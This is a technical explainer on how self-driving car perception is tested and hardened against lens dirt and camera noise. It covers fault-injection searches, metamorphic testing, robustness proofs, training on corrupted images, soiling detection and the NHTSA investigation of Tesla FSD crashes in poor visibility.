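Lasting faults raised the odds to 3.9 times normal, compared with 2.3 times for intermittent faults. This suggests that a lump of mud is more dangerous than noise that causes the same share of misses, but the comparison is not exact. In the runs with lasting faults, a random draw at the start decided whether the fault occurred at all, with a chance between 1 and 50%. On average, only 18% of these runs contained a fault, so the figure of 3.9 greatly understates the effect of a lasting fault when it is present.

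The study's second measure, the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic, is harder to accept. It averaged 8.62 m without faults and 1.73 m less in the runs assigned a lasting fault. If only 18% of those runs contained a fault, the distance in the faulty runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the 8.62 m measured without faults. Something else must have differed between the two groups of runs. The collision figures are safer to use for comparisons among the runs with fault injection switched on. In those runs, with lasting and intermittent faults combined, the odds of a collision were 13 times as high with a 50% chance of a fault as with a 1% chance.

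## Searching for the fault that causes a miss

Most of the tests described so far used faults chosen in advance or drawn at random, but far more faults are possible. On a 1,280 × 720 image, a patch that moves in steps of 10 pixels has 9,216 positions. With ten sizes, five shapes and ten noise levels, there are about 4.6 million combinations for one frame. A detector that processes 100 images a second would need almost 13 hours to process them all, and 107 days for a 20-second clip of 200 frames.

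### What random trials can rule out

Random trials mostly hit harmless combinations. Take the earlier patch, 5 degrees wide, in a camera with a 60-by-35-degree view. A pedestrian 40 m away measures about 2.4 by 0.7 degrees. If the patch lands anywhere in the image with equal chance, the probability that it hides the pedestrian completely is

(5 − 2.4)(5 − 0.7) / (55 × 30) ≈ 0.007,

or about once in 150 trials. A tester who tries 20 random patches will probably never cover the pedestrian and may conclude that the detector copes well with mud.

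A short calculation shows how much a run of successes proves. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty trips without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 6%, the figure given earlier for the CARLA tests. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a tester needs three million trials without one. At nine minutes per simulated drive, that would take 51 years on one machine.

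*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee et al., 2019) reports that 5,000 random fault injections into two industrial driving systems, run over several weeks, caused no safety hazard. By the rule of three, the hazard rate could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kind of fault and the scenes sampled. Similarly, testing 5,000 random patches on a single frame would leave every other frame untested.

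### Judging an output without labels

A search also needs a way to recognise a wrong output. Benchmarks have hand-drawn boxes around objects, but most recorded driving has none. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem. One way round it is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a program whose output should double when its input doubles. If it doesn't, the program has an error, even if nobody knows the correct output for either input. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of an object recogniser that should find the same objects in a video whether it runs forwards or backwards.

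For a camera fault, the expectation is that detections on the clean frame survive a small change. Let D(x) be the detector's boxes on the clean frame x, and D(x′) its boxes on the altered frame. The rule, called a metamorphic relation, could be:

for every box b in D(x) with at most 30% of its area hidden, D(x′) contains a box of the same class whose IoU with b is at least 0.5.

The test program draws the patch, so the tester knows how much of the pedestrian is hidden. Without the 30% limit, the relation would be wrong, because the box should disappear when a patch covers the pedestrian completely. The exact limit is a judgement. Gilroy and colleagues found that one detector's performance declined from 30% occlusion, while others declined only beyond 50%.

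Boxes close to the confidence threshold cause false alarms. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 breaks the relation, although the score has hardly changed. Testers can restrict the check to boxes that scored at least 0.7 on the clean frame, but this excludes many distant pedestrians, whose boxes are the most likely to disappear.

The relation also measures stability rather than correctness. It holds if the detector misses a cyclist in both frames, but fails if the detector marks a shadow as a car in the clean frame and noise removes the false box, even though the output has improved.

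A second relation suits solid occlusion. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* mentions that adding a restrictive filter to a search engine or database query should return a subset of the original results. An opaque patch is much like this filter, since it can remove objects from view but cannot add any. New boxes therefore count as violations, although some are harmless, because a half-covered car can correctly get a smaller box.

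Testers also apply the idea to whole vehicles. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reviews such work on drones and cars, including a method by Han and Zhou that uses metamorphic relations to identify genuine faults in automatically generated driving scenarios.

### Networks that check each other

Another substitute for labels is to compare the outputs of several networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave the same image to several networks trained for the same task and looked for images on which the networks disagreed. If only one answer is right, at least one of the disagreeing networks must be wrong.

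DeepXplore doesn't wait for a disagreement to turn up. It starts with an image that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j, and changes the image step by step to increase

J(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first two terms make J higher for images on which network j stops predicting class c while the others still predict it. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated, which steers the search towards parts of the network that earlier tests did not activate. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step, the program calculates the gradient, which measures how J would change with a small change in each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise J.

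Unlimited changes would soon produce images that no camera could take, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes. One restriction let the search only brighten or darken the whole image. Another confined the changes to one small rectangle, to imitate somebody blocking part of the camera. A third allowed only darkening, in several tiny rectangles, to imitate dirt on the lens. The search could place the rectangles anywhere. In the single rectangle it could also choose the pixel values, so the result may be a harmful pattern rather than a plain black patch.

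The tests covered three steering networks based on DAVE-2, along with image classifiers and malware detectors. Using brightness changes alone, the program found 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for each steering network from 2,000 starting images. On average, it needed less than a second per disagreement on a laptop. Pei and colleagues give only examples for the rectangles, so their work shows that a search can find harmful occlusions but doesn't measure how common they are.

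To apply the method to an object detector, the search would have to use the scores before thresholding, because the final list of boxes changes abruptly when a score crosses the threshold. The gradient is also a poorer guide to solid occlusion than to noise, because it predicts the effect of a slight change in a pixel, while mud may turn the same pixel from white to black.

A more basic limit is that all the networks can give the same wrong answer. If a black patch hides a pedestrian, three detectors will all report an empty road. Similar networks also tend to make the same mistakes. When Pei and colleagues compared two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 100 images, it found one after 616 steps on average. A car maker that checks a new detector against last month's version may therefore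 find few of the new detector's errors.

### Boxes that disappear between views

A car can also check a detector's output against what the same detector finds in another frame or from another camera. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used both checks to look for missed cars in unlabelled driving video. In the first, a tracking program follows each detected car into the next frame. If none of the detector's boxes there overlaps the tracked position by at least 50%, the detector may have missed the car. The second check uses a pair of cameras. A program works out how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, uses that distance to place the right image's boxes in the left image, and flags any that don't match a box there.

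Many of these flags are wrong, because trackers drift and a van may hide a car from one camera but not the other. A small classifier therefore checks each flag using 11 or 12 features, such as its position, its size and how much it overlaps other boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, the tracker and this classifier on images from a video game and tested them on KITTI. With the best of three detectors, the flags from tracking reached an AP of 0.94, compared with 0.87 without the classifier. The flags from the camera pair reached 0.88.

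The two checks found mostly different errors. For the same detector, tracking produced 1,335 flags and the camera pair produced 1,509, with 493 in common. The classifier takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, so it could run in a moving car.

Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot find an object the detector never detects. The AP of 0.94 doesn't reflect this limitation because it is calculated from the flags, and a car with no box in any view produces no flag.

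The tracking check works much better for noise than for mud. The tracker can flag the short gaps that noise causes, but a pedestrian on a collision course behind a patch of mud may be missing from the start. The camera pair looks more promising for mud, because mud on the left lens leaves the right one clear. But the program measures the shift between the two images by matching them, and the muddy area has nothing to match, so the program might move the pedestrian's box to the wrong place. The study did not test dirty lenses.

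### Predicting which moments are dangerous

Gradients and comparisons between views concern the network, but the same miss can be harmless in one second and fatal in the next. DriveFI, the tool that Jha and colleagues built for their 2019 study, searches for the dangerous moments. It defines a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. A fault f is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.

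Simulating every fault would take too long, so DriveFI predicts the outcome with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. The variables include the objects the car has registered, the planned commands, the throttle, the brake and the car's speed, each at three successive moments. The arrows follow the flow of data in the driving software, and training runs with and without faults supply the strength of each influence. The search then has four steps:

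1. Simulate a drive without faults and record all variables.
2. At each frame, set one variable to a wrong value and let the Bayesian network predict the car's speed and direction a moment later.
3. Calculate the new stopping distance and keep the fault if δ is no longer positive.
4. Simulate only the faults that remain.

Jha and colleagues applied DriveFI to Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, in three city scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 frames with 41 possible faults per frame, which gave 295,200 candidates in total. In less than four hours, DriveFI selected 561 of them. Simulation confirmed 460 of the 561 (82%) as hazards, and 95% of these were accidents involving a pedestrian. The 561 faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario had no critical frames because the other vehicles stayed out of the car's way. In another, the danger was greatest when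 the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake.

The published speed-up of 3,690 times is based on comparing the four hours with 615 days to simulate all of one scenario's candidates. It leaves out the 54 hours the simulator took to confirm the 561 faults, but the four hours covered three scenarios rather than one. With both corrections, the speed-up is about 760 times, not counting the training runs.

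The results also can't be compared directly with those of random injection. If 460 of 295,200 candidates are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should have hit about eight. Finding none would be very unlikely, so the random trials must have sampled different faults. Many of them apparently flipped single bits in a graphics chip, on a different driving system and in other scenarios. The selection clearly works, but comparing the two campaigns does not show how much better it is than random injection.

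The number of hazards DriveFI overlooked is also unknown. Checking 300 of the rejected faults would be simple, but even if all 300 proved harmless, the hazard rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or about 2,900 of the rejected faults.

DriveFI altered the software's outputs, not the camera image. One of the faults it injects deletes an obstacle from the list, which affects the planner as a missed detection would, but the tool doesn't show whether mud or noise could cause that deletion. For camera faults, it may be most useful as a first stage, so that testers could concentrate their patches and noise on the 68 critical frames instead of spreading them over 7,200.

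Each of the 561 faults lasted a single frame. When Jha and colleagues repeated a fault over 10 to 100 consecutive frames, even some randomly timed faults caused hazards, since the software had less chance to correct itself. Mud is more like these repeated faults because it also lasts for many frames.

### Breeding worse faults

FADE, the tool described in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, alters the sensor data. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations by combining and changing the best ones. Each candidate is one version of a fault, described by its parameters.

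FADE first runs a simulated scenario without a fault and continues only if the car drives safely. It then creates four random versions of the fault and repeats the scenario with each. It scores each version on how much it reduces the shortest time to collision and how far the car strays from its path, both compared with the fault-free run. The program then swaps parameters between the best versions, makes random changes to some, and tests the offspring. It stops when the best four stay the same for three generations.

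The clean run matters because some crashes would happen without the fault. In the CARLA tests described earlier, the car had 4 collisions in 150 trips with a perfect camera. At that rate, a search that tried 40 versions of a harmless fault would have a two-in-three chance of producing at least one collision. FADE therefore counts a fault as dangerous in a scenario only if more than five versions lead to a violation. That would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such searches.

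The researchers tested Apollo, which combines cameras and lidar, in 100 scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times. A violation could be a collision, speeding, running a red light, blocking other traffic or failing to arrive. The table gives the average number of violations for nine of the 16 camera faults.

| Camera fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 |
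| Colour noise from a faulty ISP | 33.3 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Lens covered by a bag or paper | 25.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 |
| Dust | 1.8 |
| Mist | 0.2 |

Working lidar evidently did not protect the car from a covered or noisy camera in every scenario, but it did make the car more tolerant of camera faults than of lidar faults, which caused between 51 and 95 violations. The low figures for dust and mist fit the earlier distinction between thin and opaque dirt. Some violations had causes other than missed objects, such as a reddish tint that made green traffic lights look red, so the car stopped at the junction.

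These numbers measure how often the search found a harmful version of each fault, not how often a covered lens causes trouble on the road. They also depend on the fault strengths the researchers allowed, as results on corrupted test sets do, so they do not establish that noise is more harmful than a covered lens. A version of FADE that picked parameters at random found fewer violations in the same scenarios, which supports using a guided search.

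In a test with a real vehicle, the researchers used cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. They covered parts of the lens with paper, in the positions that had caused violations in the simulator, and imitated mud with coloured confetti. In five rounds of ten cases each, they reproduced 60% of the violations from a covered lens, 62% from mud spots, 82% from a tilted lidar, 80% from a displaced lidar, and 92% from strong light on both sensors.

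The simulator was therefore right about most of the violations it predicted. But with 50 trials per fault, the true rate for a covered lens could be between about 46% and 74%. The trials also included only cases in which the simulated car had failed, so they don't show how often a real car would fail where the simulated one had passed, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

FADE scores faults by how dangerously the car drives, so its search can pass over a missed pedestrian who doesn't affect the car's path. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) instead guides one of its searches by the number of obstacles that Apollo fails to detect. This requires no labels, because the simulator places the obstacles and records their positions. The tool changes the traffic but not the camera. Combining its score with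 FADE's camera faults would allow a direct search for the patch or noise that causes a miss.

### What a proof can add

A harmful fault may exist even if a search fails to find one. A proof can determine whether one exists within a defined set of changes to a defined image.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues obtained the first such guarantee for object detectors in *Detection as Regression* (2020). Their method, median smoothing, makes 2,000 copies of an image and adds different Gaussian noise to each, with σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A denoiser cleans the copies, the detector draws boxes on them, and a program sorts the boxes so that those for the same object line up. The final position of each box edge is its median position across all copies.

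The median is hard to move. Suppose somebody changes the image by an amount δ_i in each colour value i, and the total change √(Σ δ_i²) is less than ε. The new median must then lie between two percentiles of the original results:

p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36, so the percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. If the left edge of a car's box lies between pixels 198 and 206 in the middle 85% of the copies, no change smaller than ε can move the median edge out of that range. Since the program estimates the percentiles from samples, the guarantee has a confidence of 99.999% for each edge rather than complete certainty.

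Smoothing reduced the AP of the detector YOLOv3 from 48.7% to about 32% on a collection of everyday photographs, and the method could guarantee an AP of only about 4%. The real robustness was probably better than this guarantee, because a program that searched for the most harmful small changes lowered recall by just 1.1%. The method also requires 2,000 runs of the detector for each image, or 60,000 runs a second for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

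The guarantee is also limited to changes far smaller than the faults considered here. Turning one white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is almost five times the limit. Even the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with σ = 0.08, produces a distance of about 133 on a 1,280 × 720 image. *Detection as Regression* leaves patches to future work. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) later used median smoothing to certify image-quality scores rather than detections.

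A tester doesn't need a guarantee against the worst possible change when the noise is random, because sensor noise isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. If a detector finds a pedestrian in all of 2,000 noisy copies of a frame, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the chance of a miss is at most 0.15% for that frame and that kind of noise, without any smoothing.

Solid occlusion needs a different kind of proof, and *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) develops one for image classifiers. It represents the patch as a few extra network layers, which take the patch's position, size and colour and pass the covered image to the classifier. A solver then searches for any position at which the patch changes the classification. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a harmful patch or a proof that none exists.

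The search is difficult because each neuron that replaces negative values with zero has two cases, so 600 of these neurons have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. OccRob reduces the work by dividing the image into smaller regions and checking the most likely wrong answers first.

OccRob handled networks with 70 to 1,300 such neurons, trained on handwritten digits or traffic signs. For patches of a single colour, it took between 6 seconds and 5 minutes per image on average. In another test, the patch could change each pixel it covered by a limited amount. OccRob proved a medium-sized digit classifier safe on 28 of 30 images with a patch of 2 × 2 pixels and changes of up to 0.05, but on only 8 with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and changes of up to 0.40.

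Street-scene detectors are thousands of times larger. A single early layer with 32 filters at half the resolution of a 640 × 640 image has 3.3 million outputs. A proof for a detector would also need the same exception as the metamorphic relation, or the solver would return a patch that hides the whole pedestrian.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) studies simplified networks whose internal values are limited to two options. It finds that robustness is easier to verify when the occlusion is a single colour than when every pixel in it can vary. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (November 2026) addresses patches by replacing the exact verification problem with an easier approximate one.

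For a plain black patch of fixed size, testers can find every position that causes a miss by trying them all, without a solver. A 1,280 × 720 image has at most 921,600 whole-pixel positions, which a detector running at 100 images a second can check in about 2.6 hours. The results hold for one frame and one patch size, so exhaustive testing makes most sense for the few frames that a search such as DriveFI's has marked as critical.

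## Training on faults, and noticing a degraded camera

Once testers have found faults that a detector can't handle, engineers can retrain the network on images with those faults, or make the car detect the fault and react. Retraining suits moderate noise, because the image still contains the pedestrian, but it helps much less with solid occlusion.

Suppose one in every 50 black patches in a training set completely hides a pedestrian. The patches all look the same inside, so the best score the network can learn for "pedestrian" is about 0.02, unless the surroundings contain a clue such as a zebra crossing. A planner that braked at a score of 0.02 would brake every time mud blocked part of the camera's view. By contrast, the earlier signal-to-noise calculation showed that even strong noise leaves ample evidence of a nearby pedestrian, which a network can learn to use.

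When something covers part of the lens, the car must use another sensor that sees the same area, clean the lens or stop safely. It has to notice the fault before it can respond by cleaning the lens or stopping.

### Training on noisy images

Detectors are usually trained to handle these faults with data augmentation, in which a program alters training images and keeps their labels. Added noise makes the finest patterns unreliable, so the network learns to rely more on coarser ones. The stored averages in its normalisation layers also come to reflect noisy images.

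In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained the classifier ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean images and images with strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale). Its accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, so it must have risen from about 27% to 59% on the three kinds of noise. The network gained about 32 points on faults like those in its training, compared with about 5 points on the rest.

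The small loss on clean images is worth accepting if noise is common enough. With a gain of 32 points on noisy frames and a loss of 0.2 points on clean ones, average accuracy improves once more than about 0.6% of frames are noisy. Most cars that drive at night would easily exceed that share, though a detector's gains and losses may differ from a classifier's.

Transfer to other faults is less dependable. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that training classifiers on salt-and-pepper noise did not make them robust to uniform random noise, or the reverse, although people find the two hard to tell apart. Rusak and colleagues got better transfer, perhaps partly because they tuned the strength of the noise. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise can also make networks worse at handling fog and low contrast.

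Michaelis and colleagues tried a different augmentation for object detectors, repainting training images in the styles of various paintings, which changes a car's texture but keeps its shape. Detectors trained on both the repainted and original images performed substantially better on corrupted images, although the training included none of the test corruptions. This suggests that a detector can learn to depend less on fine detail without seeing the exact fault beforehand, which is encouraging for handling noise.

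### Erasing parts of the training images

The corresponding augmentation for occlusion covers part of each training image. DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced cutout, which replaces a square of the image with a single colour. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), Zhong, Zheng and colleagues fill a rectangle with random values, varying its shape and its size, from 2 to 40% of the image.

Both methods were meant to improve results on clean images, and they did. When the head is hidden in some training images, a network has to learn to recognize legs and shoulders too. That should help when mud on the camera hides half a pedestrian, and Zhong and colleagues found that their classifier handled increasing occlusion better.

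Training a detector on occluded images requires extra care with the labels. If a patch completely hides a pedestrian but the label stays, training penalises the network for missing someone who is not visible in the image. The network can reduce this penalty by producing low-scoring boxes on dark patches. Engineers can instead drop the labels of fully hidden objects, but then the network learns to treat a black patch as empty road. The planner needs a warning that part of the view is missing, and neither choice provides one.

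Retraining on obstructed images also has practical limits. The detectors that Baris and colleagues retrained still failed badly when an obstruction affected most of a compressed image.

### Several looks at a traffic sign

A car can also get better results from a network, without retraining it, by combining several frames. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested this on cropped pictures of German, Italian and Belgian traffic signs. They injected 13 types of camera failure at 103 settings and used three networks trained on clean pictures.

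In the simplest set-up, one network classified one frame. In another, two networks each classified three successive frames as the car approached the sign, and a smaller classifier used the six resulting lists of probabilities to make the final decision. Camera failures made all the set-ups worse, but those that used several frames were significantly more robust.

The benefit depends on whether the frames fail independently. Suppose a network misreads 30% of noisy frames and the final decision is a simple majority of three. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

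3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

of cases. If one lump of mud causes the same error in all three frames, the majority is still wrong in 30% of cases. A roadside sign may at least come out from behind the mud as the car approaches, unlike a pedestrian on a collision course.

The study covers only the recognition of signs that other software has already located, so it doesn't measure how often a faulty camera would cause the car to miss a sign altogether. Atif and colleagues plan to train on injected failures next, and to develop a detector that flags imperfect frames.

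### Mud, raindrops and glare on a real car

Four years later, Lambertenghi and colleagues, the Munich group that drove a Passat with injected faults, also tried retraining. They made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the type and severity of the fault at random from their earlier tests, and kept the originals, which roughly doubled the training set. They then drove the original and the retrained steering network three times each in five conditions, this time with real mud, water and sunlight. The table shows how many drives each network completed.

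| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four bad conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 drives, while the original completed only one. If the two networks were equally good and the drives independent, a split this lopsided would happen about once in 200,000 experiments, so the improvement is real, at least on this street. The retrained network's true failure rate is less certain. At 95% confidence, its 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, and its three successes in mud are compatible with a rate as high as 63% in that condition.

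In normal conditions, the retrained network stayed closer to the reference path than the original, with an average deviation of 1.02 m compared with 1.18 m, and steered more smoothly. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training rather than the faulty images. Giving a third network the same amount of extra training on only clean images would have separated the two effects.

It is harder to judge how far the training carried over to unfamiliar faults. The altered images included artificial raindrops, sun glare, splatter and black cutouts, so three of the four bad conditions had a close counterpart in training. The wet road did not, since none of the injected faults imitated reflections on tarmac. The wet-road drives are therefore the best evidence of transfer here, but there were only three, and the original network completed one of them.

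The mud result is consistent with the limit on solid occlusion. The researchers do not state how much of the view the mud covered or how opaque it was, but enough of the road must have stayed visible for steering. A detector could still have missed a pedestrian behind the mud.

### When the test is in the training set

A corruption test is useful because its faults stand in for faults that nobody anticipated. After a network has trained on those same corruptions, its score mostly measures how well it learned them. Rusak and colleagues reported an overall gain of 10 points on ImageNet-C, but noise contributed far more to that gain than the other 12 corruptions did, so the overall figure alone makes the improvement look broader than it was.

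If the same program draws the black rectangles that simulate solid occlusion in both training and testing, a detector can learn to recognise their sharp edges and discount them. Its score then improves, but it may handle real mud, which has soft edges, no better than before. Photographed masks can cause the same problem if the same photographs appear in both the training and test sets.

The remedy is to keep entire types of fault out of the training, as well as individual images. Testers could train on Gaussian noise and test on banding, or train on drawn rectangles and test on photographed mud. With enough computing time, they can leave out each type in turn and report the score on it. Tests on trained faults can still show whether an update has undone an earlier improvement, but they aren't evidence of how the detector will handle a new type of fault.

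### Finding dirt in the image

A soiling detector is a network that detects dirt on the camera lens. Some versions divide the image into tiles and classify each tile. Others classify every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation. The output is a map showing which parts of the image are still reliable.

The main public collection for training them is WoodScape, from the car-camera maker Valeo. It has four classes: "clear" means no dirt, "transparent" means a light deposit of dust, "semi-transparent" means thicker dust or water drops that distort the shapes behind them, and "opaque" means dirt, such as mud or a leaf, that hides everything behind it. The classes run roughly from M = 0 to M = 1 in the earlier formula. Valeo's full collection has 76,448 images, of which 5,000 are public.

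In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the camera had recorded the public images in short sequences, usually seven or eight frames of the same scene, and that frames from the same sequence appear in both the published training and test folders. If the split was random, with 80% of images used for training, practically every test image has a near-identical image in the training folder. A network could then score well by memorizing the scene.

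The labels were also unreliable. Beránek and colleagues found 685 images with plain errors, such as labels cut off partway across the picture. Another 519 were ambiguous, and about 1,375 had inconsistent labels, with the same scene labeled "transparent" in one frame and "semi-transparent" in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the public images.

Most of the doubtful cases concern the two middle classes. Doubtful labels are less of a problem for solid occlusion than the totals suggest, because annotators can more easily agree on whether a lump of mud is opaque. But a cut-off label can mark an opaque region as clear, and a network trained on such labels learns to overlook mud.

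Beránek and colleagues made a new split, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing, that keeps each sequence together. Nine pixel-level networks reached accuracies of 91.2 to 94.0% on it. An earlier tile-based network from Valeo had scored 87.4% on the full collection, so the results are only roughly comparable. Removing the images with errors and ambiguities from the training set hardly changed the accuracy. Also removing the inconsistent images left only about a third of the labelled pixels, and most of the networks got clearly worse.

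They did not clean the test labels, so even a perfect soiling detector would have scored below 100%. They also did not run one network on both the old and the new split, which would have shown how much the leak inflates scores.

Per-pixel accuracy is a weak measure of safety. The patch in the collision example covered 1.2% of the image, so a soiling detector that missed it entirely but classified every other pixel correctly would score 98.8%. Recall for opaque regions would be more informative, particularly for those that block the view of the middle of the road.

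Once the car has a reliable map of the dirt, it can run a washer jet, switch to another camera or slow down. In the collision example, half of the pedestrian's height was visible at a distance of 10 m. Under the same assumptions about reaction time and grip, the car could stop within 10 m only from a speed of about 25 km/h or less. That speed is acceptable for reaching a place to stop, but not for finishing a journey on a main road.

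### Measuring noise

Noise is easier to measure than dirt. In a flat part of the picture, such as a stretch of sky, neighbouring pixels should be nearly equal, so their differences d come mostly from noise. A program can estimate σ as

σ ≈ median |d| / 0.954,

where the constant applies to independent Gaussian noise. If half of the differences are smaller than 24 steps, σ is about 25. The median keeps a few real edges from spoiling the estimate.

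The formula is less accurate on pictures from an ordinary image signal processor (ISP), which spreads noise across neighbouring pixels. If the noise in neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is less than half the true noise level. The camera's gain setting is a useful second indicator of noise.

Recognising the kind of fault is harder. Morales and Habibi trained a small network to sort camera images and radar data into 11 categories of fault, and it was right 54.4% of the time. That is well above the 9% expected from random guessing, but too unreliable for a car to choose a remedy on that basis alone.

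### False alarms and missed degradation

Every monitor of this kind needs its own threshold. A low threshold detects more degraded images but raises more false alarms, and because cameras work properly most of the time, even a small false alarm rate produces many of them. The table gives an invented example for 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them with a degraded camera.

| Setting | Degraded minutes caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
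|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 95%, false alarm in 2% of good minutes | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Strict: catches 80%, false alarm in 0.2% of good minutes | 80 | 20 | 20% |

With the sensitive setting, two out of three alerts are wrong, and drivers will probably start to ignore them. The strict setting misses four times as many minutes when the camera is degraded. If the car brakes on its own after an alert, false alarms are also dangerous, because the driver behind does not expect it to brake.

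A monitor can also raise an alarm only after a problem has lasted for some time. Waiting two seconds removes many false alarms, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in that time. That delay is reasonable for mud, which usually stays where it is, but too long when a car turns a corner into low sun.

The best compromise is probably to match the car's response to the strength of the evidence that its camera is degraded. If the evidence is weak, the car can run the washer jet, which does almost no harm if the camera is fine. If the evidence is stronger, the car can slow down. It needs to hand control to the driver or stop only when the degradation is nearly certain.

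### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-documented public case of cars that apparently failed to detect poor camera images. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, relying on cameras alone. The crashes involved glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation documents do not describe an opaque patch on a lens or Gaussian noise as a cause, so the case is evidence about warning systems and only indirectly about those two faults.

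The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2024 into four reported crashes, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

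Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect degraded visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further similar crashes. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

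Tesla says that FSD, by design, detects visibility problems and alerts the driver, according to the agency's account in The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026). The company's manuals also put much of the responsibility on the driver. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* asks owners to clean all cameras before each drive and says the car will display a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may fail to detect objects because of "camera occlusion". This warning is accurate, but a driver can act on it in time only if they notice the hazard or the car displays the message.

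Tesla began work on an improved version of the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla also says it has solved the problem of glare. In the document that closed the first stage, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation. The name suggests that the network receives raw sensor readings instead of the ISP's finished picture. This could recover detail that the ISP clips, but not light that a saturated sensor never measured. In March 2026 the agency did not yet know which cars had the update.

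The nine crashes show that the software's warnings sometimes fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. The public documents also don't include how many kilometres were driven with FSD or how many times the software warned the driver in time.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the missing information. Tesla must supply monthly mileage, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of its detection software. It must also state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and how long after that it alerts the driver.

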